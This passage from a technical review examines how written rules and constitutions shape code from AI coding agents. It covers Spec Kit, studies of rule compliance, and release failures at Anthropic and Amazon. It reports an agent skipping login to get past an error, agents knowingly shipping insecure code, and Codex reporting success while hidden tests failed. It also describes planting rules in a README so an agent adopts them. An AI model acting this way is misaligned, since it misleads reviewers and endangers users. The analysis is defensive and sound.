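The constitution is less closely tied to the coding stage. The copy of the implement command in skills.sh's *speckit implement* requires the agent to read the tasks, the plan and any design files such as the data model, but not the constitution. A rule that the plan left out may therefore never reach the agent at this stage. The variant in Tessl's *Spec-Kit Implement* closes this gap by making the agent load the constitution first and stop if the file is missing. Spec Kit's last command, `/speckit.converge`, compares the code with the specification, plan and tasks to find unfinished work, and GitHub's description of it does not mention the constitution.

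All of these checks are instructions to a model. They can catch a bad design early, when it is easy to fix, but unlike a static analyzer in CI, they don't guarantee that the same violation will fail every time.

### From a forbidden query to an accepted one

The developer asked Claude to let users filter transactions by amount, and Claude wrote this:

```
query = f"SELECT * FROM transactions WHERE amount > {amount}"
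result = await db.execute(text(query))
```

The first line pastes the amount into the text of the query. If a user sends 500, the query works. If an attacker sends a number followed by more SQL, the database may run that too, for example a second query that reads from the customer table. The code breaks SEC-002, and a validation step rejected it. The developer then had Claude regenerate the code with an explicit reference to the rule, and accepted this version:

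```
stmt = select(Transaction).where(Transaction.amount > amount)
result = await db.execute(stmt)
```

SQLAlchemy now sends the amount separately, so the database can only compare it with other amounts.

Marri describes three more violations from the same project. Claude wrote a new customer's password into the audit log, fetched accounts without checking who owned them, and accepted negative amounts in transfers, which would have moved money in the wrong direction. Marri promises security "by construction rather than inspection" in the abstract, but in each case Claude broke a rule that was already in force and the violation was found by inspection. The process is a correction loop that checks code against written rules. It is unclear whether an analyzer, a model or a person validated the code. Marri reports that regenerating code with the rule named took 1.4 rounds on average, compared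 with 3.2 for patching it by hand, but does not give the number of cases.

As printed, the accepted query returns every transaction above the amount, no matter which customer made it. The accepted transfer function has no information about who is asking, and it loads the paying account without checking who owns it. Marri may have shortened the examples, and other code may restrict the results or check the owner. As printed, though, both rewrites satisfy the rule the developer cited but break SEC-010. A pipeline of this kind should recheck every rule after each regeneration, for the same reason that a correction loop should rerun all its tests.

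### Mapping rules to lines of code

Marri's compliance traceability matrix is a table that links each rule to the code that implements it. These are three of its rows:

| Protection | File | Lines | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization check | services/account_service.py | 102–108 | Ownership verification |
| SQL injection prevention | services/*.py | All queries | SQLAlchemy ORM |
| Protection against forged requests | main.py | 47–55 | List of allowed websites |

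An auditor who asks how the bank protects accounts can go straight to lines 102 to 108. A developer about to edit that file can see which rule the change could break. A rule with no row indicates missing protection.

The format suits an ownership check, which is code at a specific location, better than a ban on pasting text into queries, which applies to the whole program. Citing a line number can't show that every query complies. *From constitution.md to Compliance*, a guide by the software company Mad Devs, adds a column for the verification method. Its row for database queries cites a rule in the static analyzer Semgrep, so the reader knows which check should fail if somebody later adds a forbidden query.

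An entry in the matrix may prove little, as the third row shows. This row covers forged requests, in which a hostile website makes a logged-in user's browser send a command to the bank. The protection it names is a list of the websites whose scripts may read the bank's responses, which stops some forged requests but not others. The application may well be safe because it expects a login token that browsers do not attach automatically, but in that case the matrix names the wrong protection.

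Marri reports that the application fully implemented all 15 rules, with 47 code locations mapped and no gaps. Yet the security measurements found three weaknesses in the same application. Both results can be correct, because a row records only that protective code exists in one place, and that code may be missing elsewhere. For example, lines 102 to 108 would be enough to give the authorization rule a row even if a different function returned account statements to anyone. Marri acknowledges that the compliance figures measure documented traceability, not actual security.

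The mapping is also open to doubt. The project schedule already lists 47 code locations on the planning day, before the developer had written the backend, so the final matrix may partly reflect the plan. Marri found manual mapping 94% accurate and automated mapping 100% accurate. Automation also matters because recorded line numbers become wrong when someone adds lines above them.

### Three weaknesses against eleven

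For the comparison, one developer built the application twice from the same requirements, both times with Claude. The developer followed the constitution for one version and used ordinary AI-assisted development for the other.

| Measure | With the constitution | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses detected | 3 | 11 |
| Time to first secure build | 4 days | 9 days |
| Rounds of security review | 1 | 4 |
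| Lines of security code | 847 | 612 |

The 73% reduction is the difference of eight weaknesses divided by 11. To see how easily chance could produce such a split, suppose that the constitution had no effect and that each of the 14 weaknesses was equally likely to end up in either version. The probability that three or fewer would fall in the constitutional version is

(1 + 14 + 91 + 364) / 2¹⁴ = 470 / 16,384, or about 2.9%.

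The terms in the bracket count the ways to choose zero, one, two or three weaknesses out of 14. This probability is one-sided, and including equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles it to 5.7%. On the same assumptions, a 95% interval for the effect runs from a reduction of about 95% to an increase of about 3%.

Even that calculation is too generous, because it treats the weaknesses as independent. A model that pastes text into one query tends to do the same in the next, and agents copy patterns from the codebase. If four of the 11 weaknesses were one mistake repeated in four places, counting them as one would be fairer. The split would then be three against eight, and the one-sided probability would rise to about 11%.

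The design of the comparison raises larger doubts than the arithmetic, because Marri does not say which version was built first. If the constitution version came second, the developer already knew where the difficulties were, which would favor the constitution. If it came first, the developer had 15 security rules in mind while building the other version, which could have made the difference look smaller than it was.

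Marri used static analysis and manual review to count the weaknesses, but does not say who did the reviewing or whether the reviewer knew which version was which. Someone who had worked with the constitution would know what it prohibits and might look hardest for those faults in the version written without it. Marri has published the code for the constitutional version, but the paper links to no code for the other, so outsiders cannot recount its 11 weaknesses.

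Besides the rules, the constitutional version also had written specifications, a plan, a validation step and targeted regeneration, any of which could have reduced the number of weaknesses. A better control would go through the same steps without the 15 rules. Reviewers who did not know which program was which would then attack both with working exploits, as *BaxBench* does. The experiment would also need many applications and developers.

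The speed result is even harder to interpret. According to the schedule, the developer spent the first five days on the constitution, the specification and the plan, and started the backend in the second week. The four days to a secure build must therefore count only from the start of coding. With the five days of preparation, the total is nine, the same as for the version without a constitution. It is also unclear what Marri means by a "secure" build, or whether it came before or after the discovery of the three weaknesses.

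Marri also calls the constitutional version "38% more thorough" because it has 847 lines of security code instead of 612. The extra lines may add protection, or they may provide the same protection in more code.

Marri acknowledges some of these problems, noting that one project cannot support firm quantitative claims, that the developer had security training and knew about the study, and that other teams need to repeat the work. Farrag later evaluated Spec Kit as part of the pilot with three teams, but did not repeat Marri's comparison. Until somebody does, the 73% is best treated as the result of one encouraging trial.

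### Fifteen rules or five

Marri also varied the number of rules that Claude received with each request:

| Rules in the prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|
| All 15 | 78% |
| 5 to 8, arranged in a hierarchy | 91% |
| 3 to 5 relevant ones | 96% |

Marri's explanation is that a large constitution may not fit in the model's context, which would cut off some of the rules. That is unlikely with 15 short rules, which fill a page or two. The model may instead give each rule less weight when there are more of them. The difference could also come from the scoring, since it is easier to comply with four rules than with 15. Marri does not report the number of requests or how compliance was measured, so the difference is worth testing in a controlled experiment before anyone relies on it.

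If the effect is real, somebody has to decide which rules are relevant, and can get it wrong. An engineer might describe the invoice feature as turning a database record into a PDF. A person or program selecting rules from that description could easily choose the ones on input validation and error messages and leave out the one on permissions. Claude might then follow every rule in its prompt and still omit the ownership check. A team can reduce this risk by showing the model a few rules while it writes and checking the finished code against all of them.

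### What the rules leave out

Marri derived the rules from catalogues of known weaknesses, so they cannot cover new kinds of attack. They also do not cover business logic, such as a bank's daily limit on how much a customer can transfer. Code that fails to enforce that limit may contain no technical weakness. The method also depends on the model's ability to turn a written rule into correct code.

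A constitution can have gaps even for well-known weaknesses, and Marri warns that these gaps produce no warning. The accepted transfer function appears to contain a race condition, a type of fault that is in the CWE catalogue but that none of the 15 rules addresses. The function checks that the balance is high enough and then subtracts the amount, without locking the account in between. Two transfers that arrive together could both pass the check against a balance of $100 and each send $100. The matrix would not reveal the missing rule, because it can only reveal rules that lack code.

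Mad Devs recommends starting from a threat model, a list of what an attacker might want and how they might get it, and writing at least one prohibition and one required safeguard for each threat. This makes missing rules easier to notice, but only for threats the team has thought of. In the guide's example, which is constructed and not a measured project, the constitution does not cover a race condition that a reviewer finds.

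### Spec Kit's constitution in use

Spec Kit has spread quickly. It had more than 96,000 stars (user bookmarks) on GitHub in May 2026, and it reached version 1.0.0 a year after its first commit. Star counts do not measure how many teams maintain a constitution or follow it. In Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Spec Kit Takes Off as Antidote to Piecemeal 'Vibe Coding'* (2026), lead maintainer Manfred Riem warns that the coding agent is "still an intern".

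GitHub's *Spec Kit* presents the constitution as a one-time step. For smaller features, the quick-start guide offers a shorter path that omits both the constitution command and `/speckit.analyze`. If the project already has a constitution, the plan can still be based on it, but without `/speckit.analyze` the team loses the separate check that would rate a violation as critical. Small features can have serious security faults, as the invoice page does.

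The rules people write vary a great deal. The guide's sample constitution, for a task-management program, calls the application "Security-First" and requires validation of all user inputs, yet its sample specification includes no login in the first phase. This is only a demonstration, but "Security-First" is the kind of principle that Marri found too vague to enforce. In a project from February 2026, Reimes turned the principles into checkboxes in the plan template, with items such as whether the plan documents a library's boundaries and defines its command-line interface. A reviewer can check these items by reading the plan, although a ticked box does not prove that the code will match.

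For stricter checks, GitHub suggests using presets, which replace the standard templates, to require regulatory traceability or a security review of every plan. Its site also lists extensions from outside developers that add compliance gates. Mad Devs advises teams to decide how they will enforce each rule as soon as they write it. An analyzer can find text pasted into queries, and a dependency scanner can find packages with known faults, but a person has to judge most questions about how customer data is handled. Mad Devs also warns that some agents will not read the constitution unless a rules file such as AGENTS.md refers to it.

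### Protecting the constitution

Because every later step relies on the constitution, a change to it can do more damage than a change to ordinary code. If an attacker replaced "MUST" with "SHOULD" in SEC-010, agents could treat ownership checks as optional in every new feature, and the existing code would look the same. Marri cites a study in which Liu and colleagues found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 agent skills, which steer agents much as a constitution does.

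An attacker may be able to change the constitution without permission to edit it. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *speckit-constitution* (2026), an automated audit of a repackaged version of the constitution command, noted that the agent reads the project's README and other documents with no marker separating their content from its instructions. It may also overwrite documentation and skill files. A sentence planted in the README could therefore become a rule. The audit rated this risk as low and the command as safe overall, but the consequences would be greater in a project where many people can edit the documentation.

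Marri recommends giving the constitution the same access controls, review and integrity checks as the settings of a live system. Mad Devs specifies that two senior engineers and the security lead must approve any change to the rules, and that an exception needs a written justification, a named owner and an expiry date. An agent cannot obtain an exception by rewording its request.

Version numbers help reviewers notice changes, but they can make a dangerous change look minor. In the scheme Mintlify describes for Spec Kit, removing a principle counts as a major change and relaxing one as a minor change. Extending a login token's life from 15 minutes to 15 days would be minor, although a thief could use a stolen token for 1,440 times as long. A security team would do better to require the same approval for every change that loosens a rule, and to protect analyzer settings and CI files the same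 way.

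## Experiments on whether written rules change the code that models write

Marri's comparison could not separate the effect of the written rules from the effect of the planning and checking around them. Other researchers have isolated the rules by giving agents the same task with and without them. A short security instruction can prevent many vulnerabilities, but ordinary rules files have little measurable effect on whether the code works. Agents follow some rules nearly every time and others almost never.

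### Seventy vulnerabilities, replayed

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, studied software that agents had written almost entirely, with people contributing at most a tenth of the code. They audited 200 web applications that were open to the public and confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities. Only 18 of the applications had none. By reading the code and its history, they sorted the vulnerabilities into three classes:

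- **Memory defects** (14%): a security requirement gets lost as the project grows. In one application, the agent added a key check to a new set of routes and left 11 older handlers unprotected.
- **Objective defects** (23%): the agent puts a working demo or a quick fix ahead of security. One agent got around a login error by adding a route that skipped the login.
- **Knowledge defects** (63%): neither the user nor the agent recognizes a security requirement. Most of these involve rules that nobody stated, so the ownership check on the invoice page belongs here.

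For the experiment, they chose 70 of the vulnerabilities and restored each codebase to its state before the vulnerability appeared. An agent then built the same feature again, three times under each of eight configurations. The baseline was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with a short request from a non-expert, and each of the other configurations differed from it in one way. The table shows how often the vulnerability came back.

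| Change to the baseline | All runs | Memory | Objective | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 19.6% | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| "Write well-structured code" | 22.9% | 15.7% | 27.5% | 23.3% |
| "Review your changes" | 23.8% | 17.6% | 31.9% | 21.1% |
| "Ready for production" | 11.0% | 7.8% | 17.4% | 7.8% |
| Security-hardening skill | 11.9% | 13.7% | 17.4% | 6.7% |
| Detailed technical prompt | 45.7% | 39.2% | 55.1% | 42.2% |

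Asking for well-structured code cut objective defects by 10.1 percentage points, and asking for a self-check cut them by 5.8 points. Neither reduced knowledge defects. Overall, there were 48 returns with the first request and 50 with the second, compared with 54 for the baseline. Differences this small could easily be chance, since the three identical runs gave different results in 22% of cases.

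The hardening skill, a set of security instructions published by Osmani, cut knowledge defects by two thirds. The phrase "ready for production" did about as well, although it contains no security rule. This suggests that the model already had much of the knowledge it had failed to apply, and that a few words about the code's purpose were enough to make it apply more of it.

The phrase "ready for production" did not help when the user's own instructions were unsafe. In one audited application, a CLAUDE.md file instructed the agent to put a secret key in the code after shifting each character by one or two places, which anyone can reverse. Such faults reappeared in 3 of 12 runs with the phrase, 1 of 12 at baseline and none with the hardening skill. The numbers are very small, but the lack of improvement with the phrase makes sense, because a general request for quality gives the agent no reason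 to overrule a specific instruction.

The detailed technical prompt was the only change to the request that made results worse, by 20 points. Deng and colleagues read the agents' traces and concluded that the detail made the agents follow the request more literally and left them less room for their own judgment about security. A long specification that never mentions ownership may therefore be more dangerous than a short one.

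The results do not include whether the rebuilt features worked. As with Surikov's repairs, an agent could have avoided some vulnerabilities by building less.

### Hints, and code that keeps growing

A specific warning might help more than a general instruction. This can be tested on SusVibes, the benchmark on which current agents wrote working but insecure code in about four in ten tasks. According to *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), each task is to add a feature that a human developer once implemented with a vulnerability and later patched. The request describes the feature without mentioning the security risk, much as a user unaware of the risk would. One set of tests checks whether the feature works, and another checks whether the code prevents the exploit.

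According to Kadam's summary of the original study, most of the agents' working solutions were insecure even when the request included a hint about the vulnerability. The hints may still have reduced the share of insecure solutions, but a team that knows about a risk would be unwise to rely on mentioning it in the request.

Another benchmark, SlopCodeBench, measures how wordy code becomes and how far its structure erodes as agents repeatedly extend their own work. Kadam reports that both problems got worse in most projects, and that explicit guidance on quality lowered their initial levels but did not slow the degradation.

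The relative benefit of such guidance therefore shrinks with each extension. Suppose a hypothetical program starts with 40 faults and gains 10 with each extension, and guidance halves only the starting number. After ten extensions, the guided version has 120 faults instead of 140, only 14% fewer. A team that expects its code to last needs something that removes faults as they accumulate, such as the regular clean-up tasks that Lopopolo's team runs.

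### Rules files and task success

Most rules files cover more than security. They describe the codebase, its build and test commands, and the team's conventions, in the hope that agents will complete more tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such files help, using four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. The study used 300 tasks from SWE-bench, whose repositories had no rules files, and a new set of 138 tasks from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had written them.

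Files written by a model lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the SWE-bench tasks and 2% on the new ones. The developers' own files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones. The effect on cost was clearer. Model-written files raised the average cost by 20% on one set of tasks and 23% on the other, and with Claude Code the developers' files raised the average cost of a task from $1.15 to $1.30.

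The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it did not. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains the cost but seldom turned a failure into a success. Overviews of the codebase, which agent developers recommend, did not help the agents reach the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues advise leaving out model-written files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements that the repository does not already state.

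Lulla and colleagues had earlier found that rules files made agents faster. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tried to reconcile the two results by running Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks from three repositories. The agents worked with no guidance, with the whole AGENTS.md in the prompt, or with a folder of documents, like OpenAI's, that they could open when needed.

| | No guidance | Whole file in the prompt | Documents on demand |
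|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

The table gives the share of runs that passed the hidden tests. The differences are no larger than chance would produce, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri calculates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point difference.

Khatri examined runs that had failed only a few tests, where one more fact might have made the difference, and found that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge of the repository. One task required the program to renew a login token before it expired. The agent instead wrote code that waited for a request to fail and then tried again, a mistake that nothing in the project's AGENTS.md would have prevented.

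One project's file did save time. It warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning in its prompt, Claude ran the whole suite an average of 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and the average run fell from 45 minutes to 34. This result covers only five tasks, and Khatri found it after the fact, but one would expect a rules file to help in this way, because the warning was short and specific and the agent could not easily have guessed it.

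Khatri also suggests why earlier studies disagreed. A rules file can only change the outcome of a task that an agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, 6 had such mixed results for one agent but not the other. Two studies with different agents could therefore reach different conclusions from the same tasks.

### How often agents follow a rule

A rule can matter to a team even if it doesn't affect test results. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, measured compliance with an unambiguous rule. The rules file required the comment `// @tracked` as the first line of every new or changed function. Without the file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the comment in none of 524 functions, so any compliance was a response to the rule.

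With the file, Sonnet added the comment to between 60% and 68% of functions, depending on the version of the file. McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, moved the rule from the top to the bottom, and split the guidance across several files, but none of these changes made a detectable difference. The evidence that length does not matter is fairly strong, but the experiment could have missed an effect of a few percentage points from position or splitting.

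The task mattered more. Sonnet complied in 71% of functions when it built a new dashboard and in 45% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also fell as a session went on. On average, each further function had 5.6% lower odds of carrying the comment, which at 68% compliance is a drop of about one percentage point. The fall was steeper in the dashboard's component files, where nearly all of the first three functions in a session had the comment, compared with 66% of the fourth to fifteenth and 14% of the sixteenth to twenty-third. McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis, so it needs an independent test, but it is a good reason to check the end of a long change at least as carefully as the beginning.

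Newer models may do better. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 82%, but it ran on a later version of Claude Code that lets the model reason before answering, so the higher score may not be due to the model alone.

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) studied compliance in real projects, using 621 versions of rules files and 6,541 commits that agents made while those files were in force. One model extracted the individual instructions, and another wrote a small program to check each one. The researchers kept a program only if it passed at least two made-up examples and largely agreed with a second, independently written program. They could then test 2,053 instructions against at least one relevant commit.

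Agents followed 54% of these instructions in every relevant commit, 37% in none, and only 8% in some. Many instructions had just one relevant commit, so agents could only follow them always or never, but the split hardly changed among instructions with five or more. The average compliance rate of 60% is therefore misleading. A team with ten rules can expect agents to follow several almost always and several never, rather than each about 60% of the time. Checking a few weeks of commits can show which rules agents follow.

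These figures are rough. One of the researchers read a sample of the checking programs and found that 29% did not implement their instruction correctly. Some required a file name that the rules file had given only as an example. The study also did not test the agents without the rules, so they may have followed some of the instructions they always followed even if no one had written them down.

### Habits from training

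Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, offers a partial explanation for the split. Tang gave models 12 programming tasks with six constraints each, and marked two constraints per task in advance as contrary to the way a model would normally write the program. Models met 99.8% of the ordinary constraints and 90.5% of the contrary ones. Abbreviating the constraints to tags cut their length by 71% and made no detectable difference.

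Most of the failures came from a few rules. One required a web page's styling to be in a separate file, and the models broke it in 17 of 21 runs, mostly by writing the styles into the page's own code. In a follow-up, a rule banned urllib, a standard Python library for working with web addresses. The model opened its network connections without urllib, but in all nine runs it still used the library to split addresses into their parts. It broke none of the follow-up's other seven contrary rules.

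A rule that matches the model's habits adds little, and a rule that opposes a strong habit often fails, so the second kind needs a linter to enforce it. Tang also suggests spelling out the steps of the permitted method instead of only forbidding the usual one, but did not test this.

These habits come from training, so a model's developer could in principle change them through training, as Constitutional AI does with general principles. None of the experiments in this section tried this. Deng and colleagues compared three models from one family and found that vulnerabilities came back in 39.5% of runs with the weakest model, 25.7% with the middle one and 26.2% with the strongest, so a more capable model helped only up to a point. The researchers propose training models specifically to keep code secure under pressure to get it working.

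Such training would need careful measurement, because the fine-tuned models in Kadam's experiment improved mainly on the analyzer's own counts. A convincing test would attack the code with exploits and include kinds of weakness that were absent from the training. For example, a model trained on rules about database queries might learn only to write safer queries. It would also have to omit ownership checks less often to show that it had learned a broader principle.

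### When two rules conflict

A rules file can also do harm when its rules conflict. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a 278-word rules file and small tasks with hidden tests. The file required agents to do exactly what each task specified. It also required idempotency keys, identifiers that let a server recognize a repeated request so that a customer who clicks twice pays once. The tasks did not specify these keys, so the two rules conflicted, which Dhuri had not noticed when writing the file.

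Three agents followed the task, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex followed the rule about keys, and its score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. With an unrelated file of the same length it scored 100%, so the content of the rules caused the drop. The study is small, with one run of each combination. Dhuri's tests also count following the task as correct when it conflicts with the rule, whereas a payments company that wanted the keys would have judged the other three agents wrong.

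Other conflicts have milder effects. When McMillan added a second file that prohibited the kind of comments the main file required, compliance stayed at 64%. In one of Tang's tasks, the rule that styles must be in a separate file conflicted with a rule that all output must be in one file, so no program could satisfy both.

When rules conflict, the remedy is to state which one takes priority, for example "add idempotency keys to any request that moves money, even if the task does not mention them". An agent is unlikely to report a conflict, as Dhuri's experiment shows, but a team can find many of them by running a few old tasks with and without the rules file and looking for tests that fail only with it.

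### Why an agent's report cannot be the check

In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. The reports were accurate about the tests that Codex had written. But in each step Codex had based the code, the tests and the report on the same interpretation of the task, so all three were consistent and none could reveal the mistake.

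Knowing a rule does not guarantee that an agent will follow it. Deng and colleagues read the traces of the 434 runs in which a vulnerability came back. In 90 of them, the agent had explicitly recognized the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a comment or warning instead of a fix. An agent that can describe a risk correctly can also claim convincingly that it has dealt with the risk, even when it has not. Deng and colleagues recommend that any risk an agent raises should block the change until someone resolves it.

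Tang's numbers are weak support for the conclusion that models overstate their compliance. An auditing model, separate from the one that wrote the code, rated compliance at 96.3%, while an automatic scorer put it at 95.0%. The scorer's figure matches its original count of 73 failures in 1,482 checks, but Tang later found that 26 of those failures were scorer errors. Correcting them leaves 47 failures and raises compliance to 96.8%, slightly above the auditor's estimate, so the overstatement disappears. The errors also show that programs that check rules need testing too.

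It is especially tempting to rely on an agent's report that it followed a rule when the code contains no evidence either way. Voria and colleagues give the example of "run the linter", which leaves no trace in the files. The team can run the linter in CI instead of relying on the agent's report.

### Remedies for other weak rules

Written rules are often vague. Of the 14,902 instructions that Voria and colleagues extracted from real projects, at most 44% were explicit, specified a concrete action, and could be checked in the resulting files. In the sample that a person reviewed, the share was 28%. The best remedy is to rewrite a vague rule so that it describes something visible in the code. For example, "Handle invoices securely" could become "Every query on the invoice table must filter by the logged-in account", which specifies what the agent should write and allows a linter to look for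 queries that lack the filter.

Too many rules may also be a problem, although the evidence is mixed. In Marri's banking study, compliance fell as the number of rules in the prompt grew, and OpenAI's team abandoned its single large AGENTS.md. McMillan found no effect of length, but that experiment measured compliance with one rule as the text around it grew, which is easier than obeying dozens of rules at once. To shorten the rules file to what the agent needs to know while it writes, a team can delete rules that agents follow without being told and use CI to enforce those that a program can check.

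When the model lacks knowledge, the remedy depends on what kind is missing. For general security practice, a hardening skill or even the words "ready for production" may be enough to get the model to apply what it already knows. But no model can work out facts about the business, such as that an accountant at a customer's head office may see the invoices of every branch, while a branch manager may see only one branch's. Someone has to write those facts into the request and turn them into tests with several users. If the agent knows the requirement but implements it badly, as in Khatri's example of the login token, more text will probably not help, and a failing test will be more effective.

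No program can test some rules, such as "write code that a new colleague can understand". Security rules are often hard to automate too. Voria and colleagues' method produced an accepted checking program for only 48 of 99 security instructions (48%), compared with 63% of instructions overall. For these rules, a judge model can check each change against one rule at a time and cite the lines that seem to break it. Because judge models are often wrong, it is best for a person to check their objections. That person's decisions also give the team examples of how the rule applies. If the same violation keeps appearing in a recognizable form, the team can add a linter check for it.

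## Failures after release and rules for human approval

Code can pass every test and review and still cause harm through the way a company releases it. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released a working version of Claude Code but accidentally published its source code, because the package that customers download included a file meant for internal use.

### How Claude Code's source leaked

Anthropic writes Claude Code in TypeScript and distributes it through npm, a public registry of software packages. A build program first turns the source into compact JavaScript that people can hardly read. It can also produce a source map, a file that links the compact code to the original lines so that developers can trace errors. Anyone who has the source map may be able to recover the original code.

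Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code to npm with its source map included. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), the security researcher Chaofan Shou discovered the file and posted about it on X, and within hours people had copied the code to several GitHub repositories. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the leak contained nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code. Accounts differ on where the code was stored. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026), which proposes a release check in response to the leak, says the 59.8 MB source map contained it, but Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) says the file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage.

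Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error" and said that it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. DevOps Daily's *Claude Code Source Leaked via npm Source Maps* reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said the team had done one of the manual release steps incorrectly. An outside researcher suspected that somebody had bypassed the normal safeguards, but Anthropic denied this, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026). If the denial is right, the normal safeguards failed to stop the file. An early version of Claude Code had leaked in a similar way in February 2025, so the company had reason to add a permanent check.

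The earlier gates were badly placed to catch the file. Tests run the program, and the program worked. Static analyzers and reviewers usually look at the source code, while a source map is a normal product of the build and need not appear in any pull request. The gate that could have caught it is a check of the finished package just before publication. The command `npm pack --dry-run` lists what a package would contain without publishing it, and a release program could compare that list with an approved one. In simplified form:

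```
approved:  cli.js  package.json  README.md
found:     cli.js  cli.js.map  package.json  README.md
result:    block, because cli.js.map is not approved
```

A list of approved files is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it also blocks file types nobody thought to forbid. Withdrawing the version afterwards could not replace this safeguard because it did not remove the copies on GitHub.

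### VibeGuard, a check on the package

Cherny's remedy was more automation, with Claude checking the results, instead of more manual steps. Xie also favors automation, but with fixed rules. VibeGuard runs between the build and publication, and its five scanners look for different problems:

| Scanner | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Source maps | Maps that contain original code, and links to maps in the compiled files |
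| Configuration | Missing or incomplete rules about which files to publish |
| Stray files | Private keys, settings files, debug logs and files of unusual size |
| Secrets | Text that looks like a password or an access key |
| Dependencies | Outside packages with no fixed version, and scripts that run on installation |

Each finding has a severity and a suggested repair. Under the default policy, VibeGuard blocks a release that has any critical or high-severity finding or more than five medium ones. It also blocks any source map that contains original code. The permissive policy allows up to three high-severity findings and ten medium ones.

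Xie tested VibeGuard on eight invented projects, seven with planted faults and one clean. Xie scored five categories in each project, for 40 decisions in total. VibeGuard found all 17 real problems (100% recall) and raised two false alarms, so 17 of its 19 detections were correct (89.5% precision). It let the clean project through and blocked the other seven under every policy.

These numbers are weak evidence about real releases. Xie built the scanners, planted the faults and decided which findings to expect, and accepts that the recall is an upper bound. The test included only one clean project, so it provides almost no evidence about false rejections. A gate that blocked half of all good releases would have an even chance of letting that project through. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, since the project descriptions list 16 planted problems but the results count 17 detections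 as correct. Xie says existing tools leave this gap open, but did not run any of them on the same projects.

One of the eight projects recreates the Claude Code leak, and VibeGuard raised ten findings on it, two of them critical. The recreation follows Xie's own account of the leak, in which the project lacked an adequate rule for excluding files and a bug in Bun, the tool that builds Claude Code, made the problem worse. According to AkitaOnRails (2026), Bun's creator said the bug affected a different part of Bun and had nothing to do with Claude Code. This dispute matters little for the gate, because a source map in the package is a problem however it got there.

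Xie presents the leak as a failure of AI-written software, because the head of Claude Code had said that Claude wrote all of his contributions. But Anthropic says that people got a manual step wrong, and nothing in its explanation suggests that a model wrote a faulty configuration.

### Amazon's disputed approval rule

Amazon reportedly responded to outages on its retail website in early March 2026 with a different remedy, more human approval. According to internal documents described by NDTV, Amazon lost about 120,000 orders because of wrong delivery times on 2 March and 6.3 million because of an outage on 5 March. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, published in the Financial Times, then reported that senior vice president Dave Treadwell had told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

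Amazon disputes this in a correction on its website, which states that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, the company said, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than they should have. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. But in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, it denied only that these engineers need senior sign-off on *every* AI-assisted change.

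The role of AI is also in dispute. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for Treadwell's meeting. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but the phrase was deleted before the meeting. Its presence in the first version does not establish the cause of any particular outage.

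News reports based on internal documents consistently describe a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers must get each change reviewed by two people, record it in a documentation and approval tool, and pass automated reliability checks. These rules reportedly apply whether or not AI helped with the change.

That is a better boundary than whether AI was used. The internal documents attribute the larger outage, on 5 March, to a change that somebody deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. A new sign-off rule does little about people who skip the existing process, but a deployment system that refuses any change without a recorded approval would have blocked this one.

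An earlier dispute at Amazon's cloud business points to the same weakness, since on either account one engineer's session had more access than it should have had. According to Futurism, employees told the Financial Times that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that in two outages nobody had needed a second person's approval. Amazon acknowledged one disruption, in December 2025, and blamed a misconfigured role, GeekWire reported.

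### Matching oversight to risk

Requiring approval for everything can also weaken oversight. Amazon's top security engineer argued in June 2026 that human approval breaks down with repetition, according to *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026). One response is to reserve people's attention for the changes that could do the most harm, as Anthropic does with its risk tiers and sampled audits.

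Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, worked out such a scheme for banks and other regulated companies. A program assigns each task to one of three levels by applying these rules in order:

1. If the code belongs to a function for which a regulator requires human oversight, such as credit approval, the task goes to level 1, the strictest.
2. If it affects customers directly, it goes to level 2.
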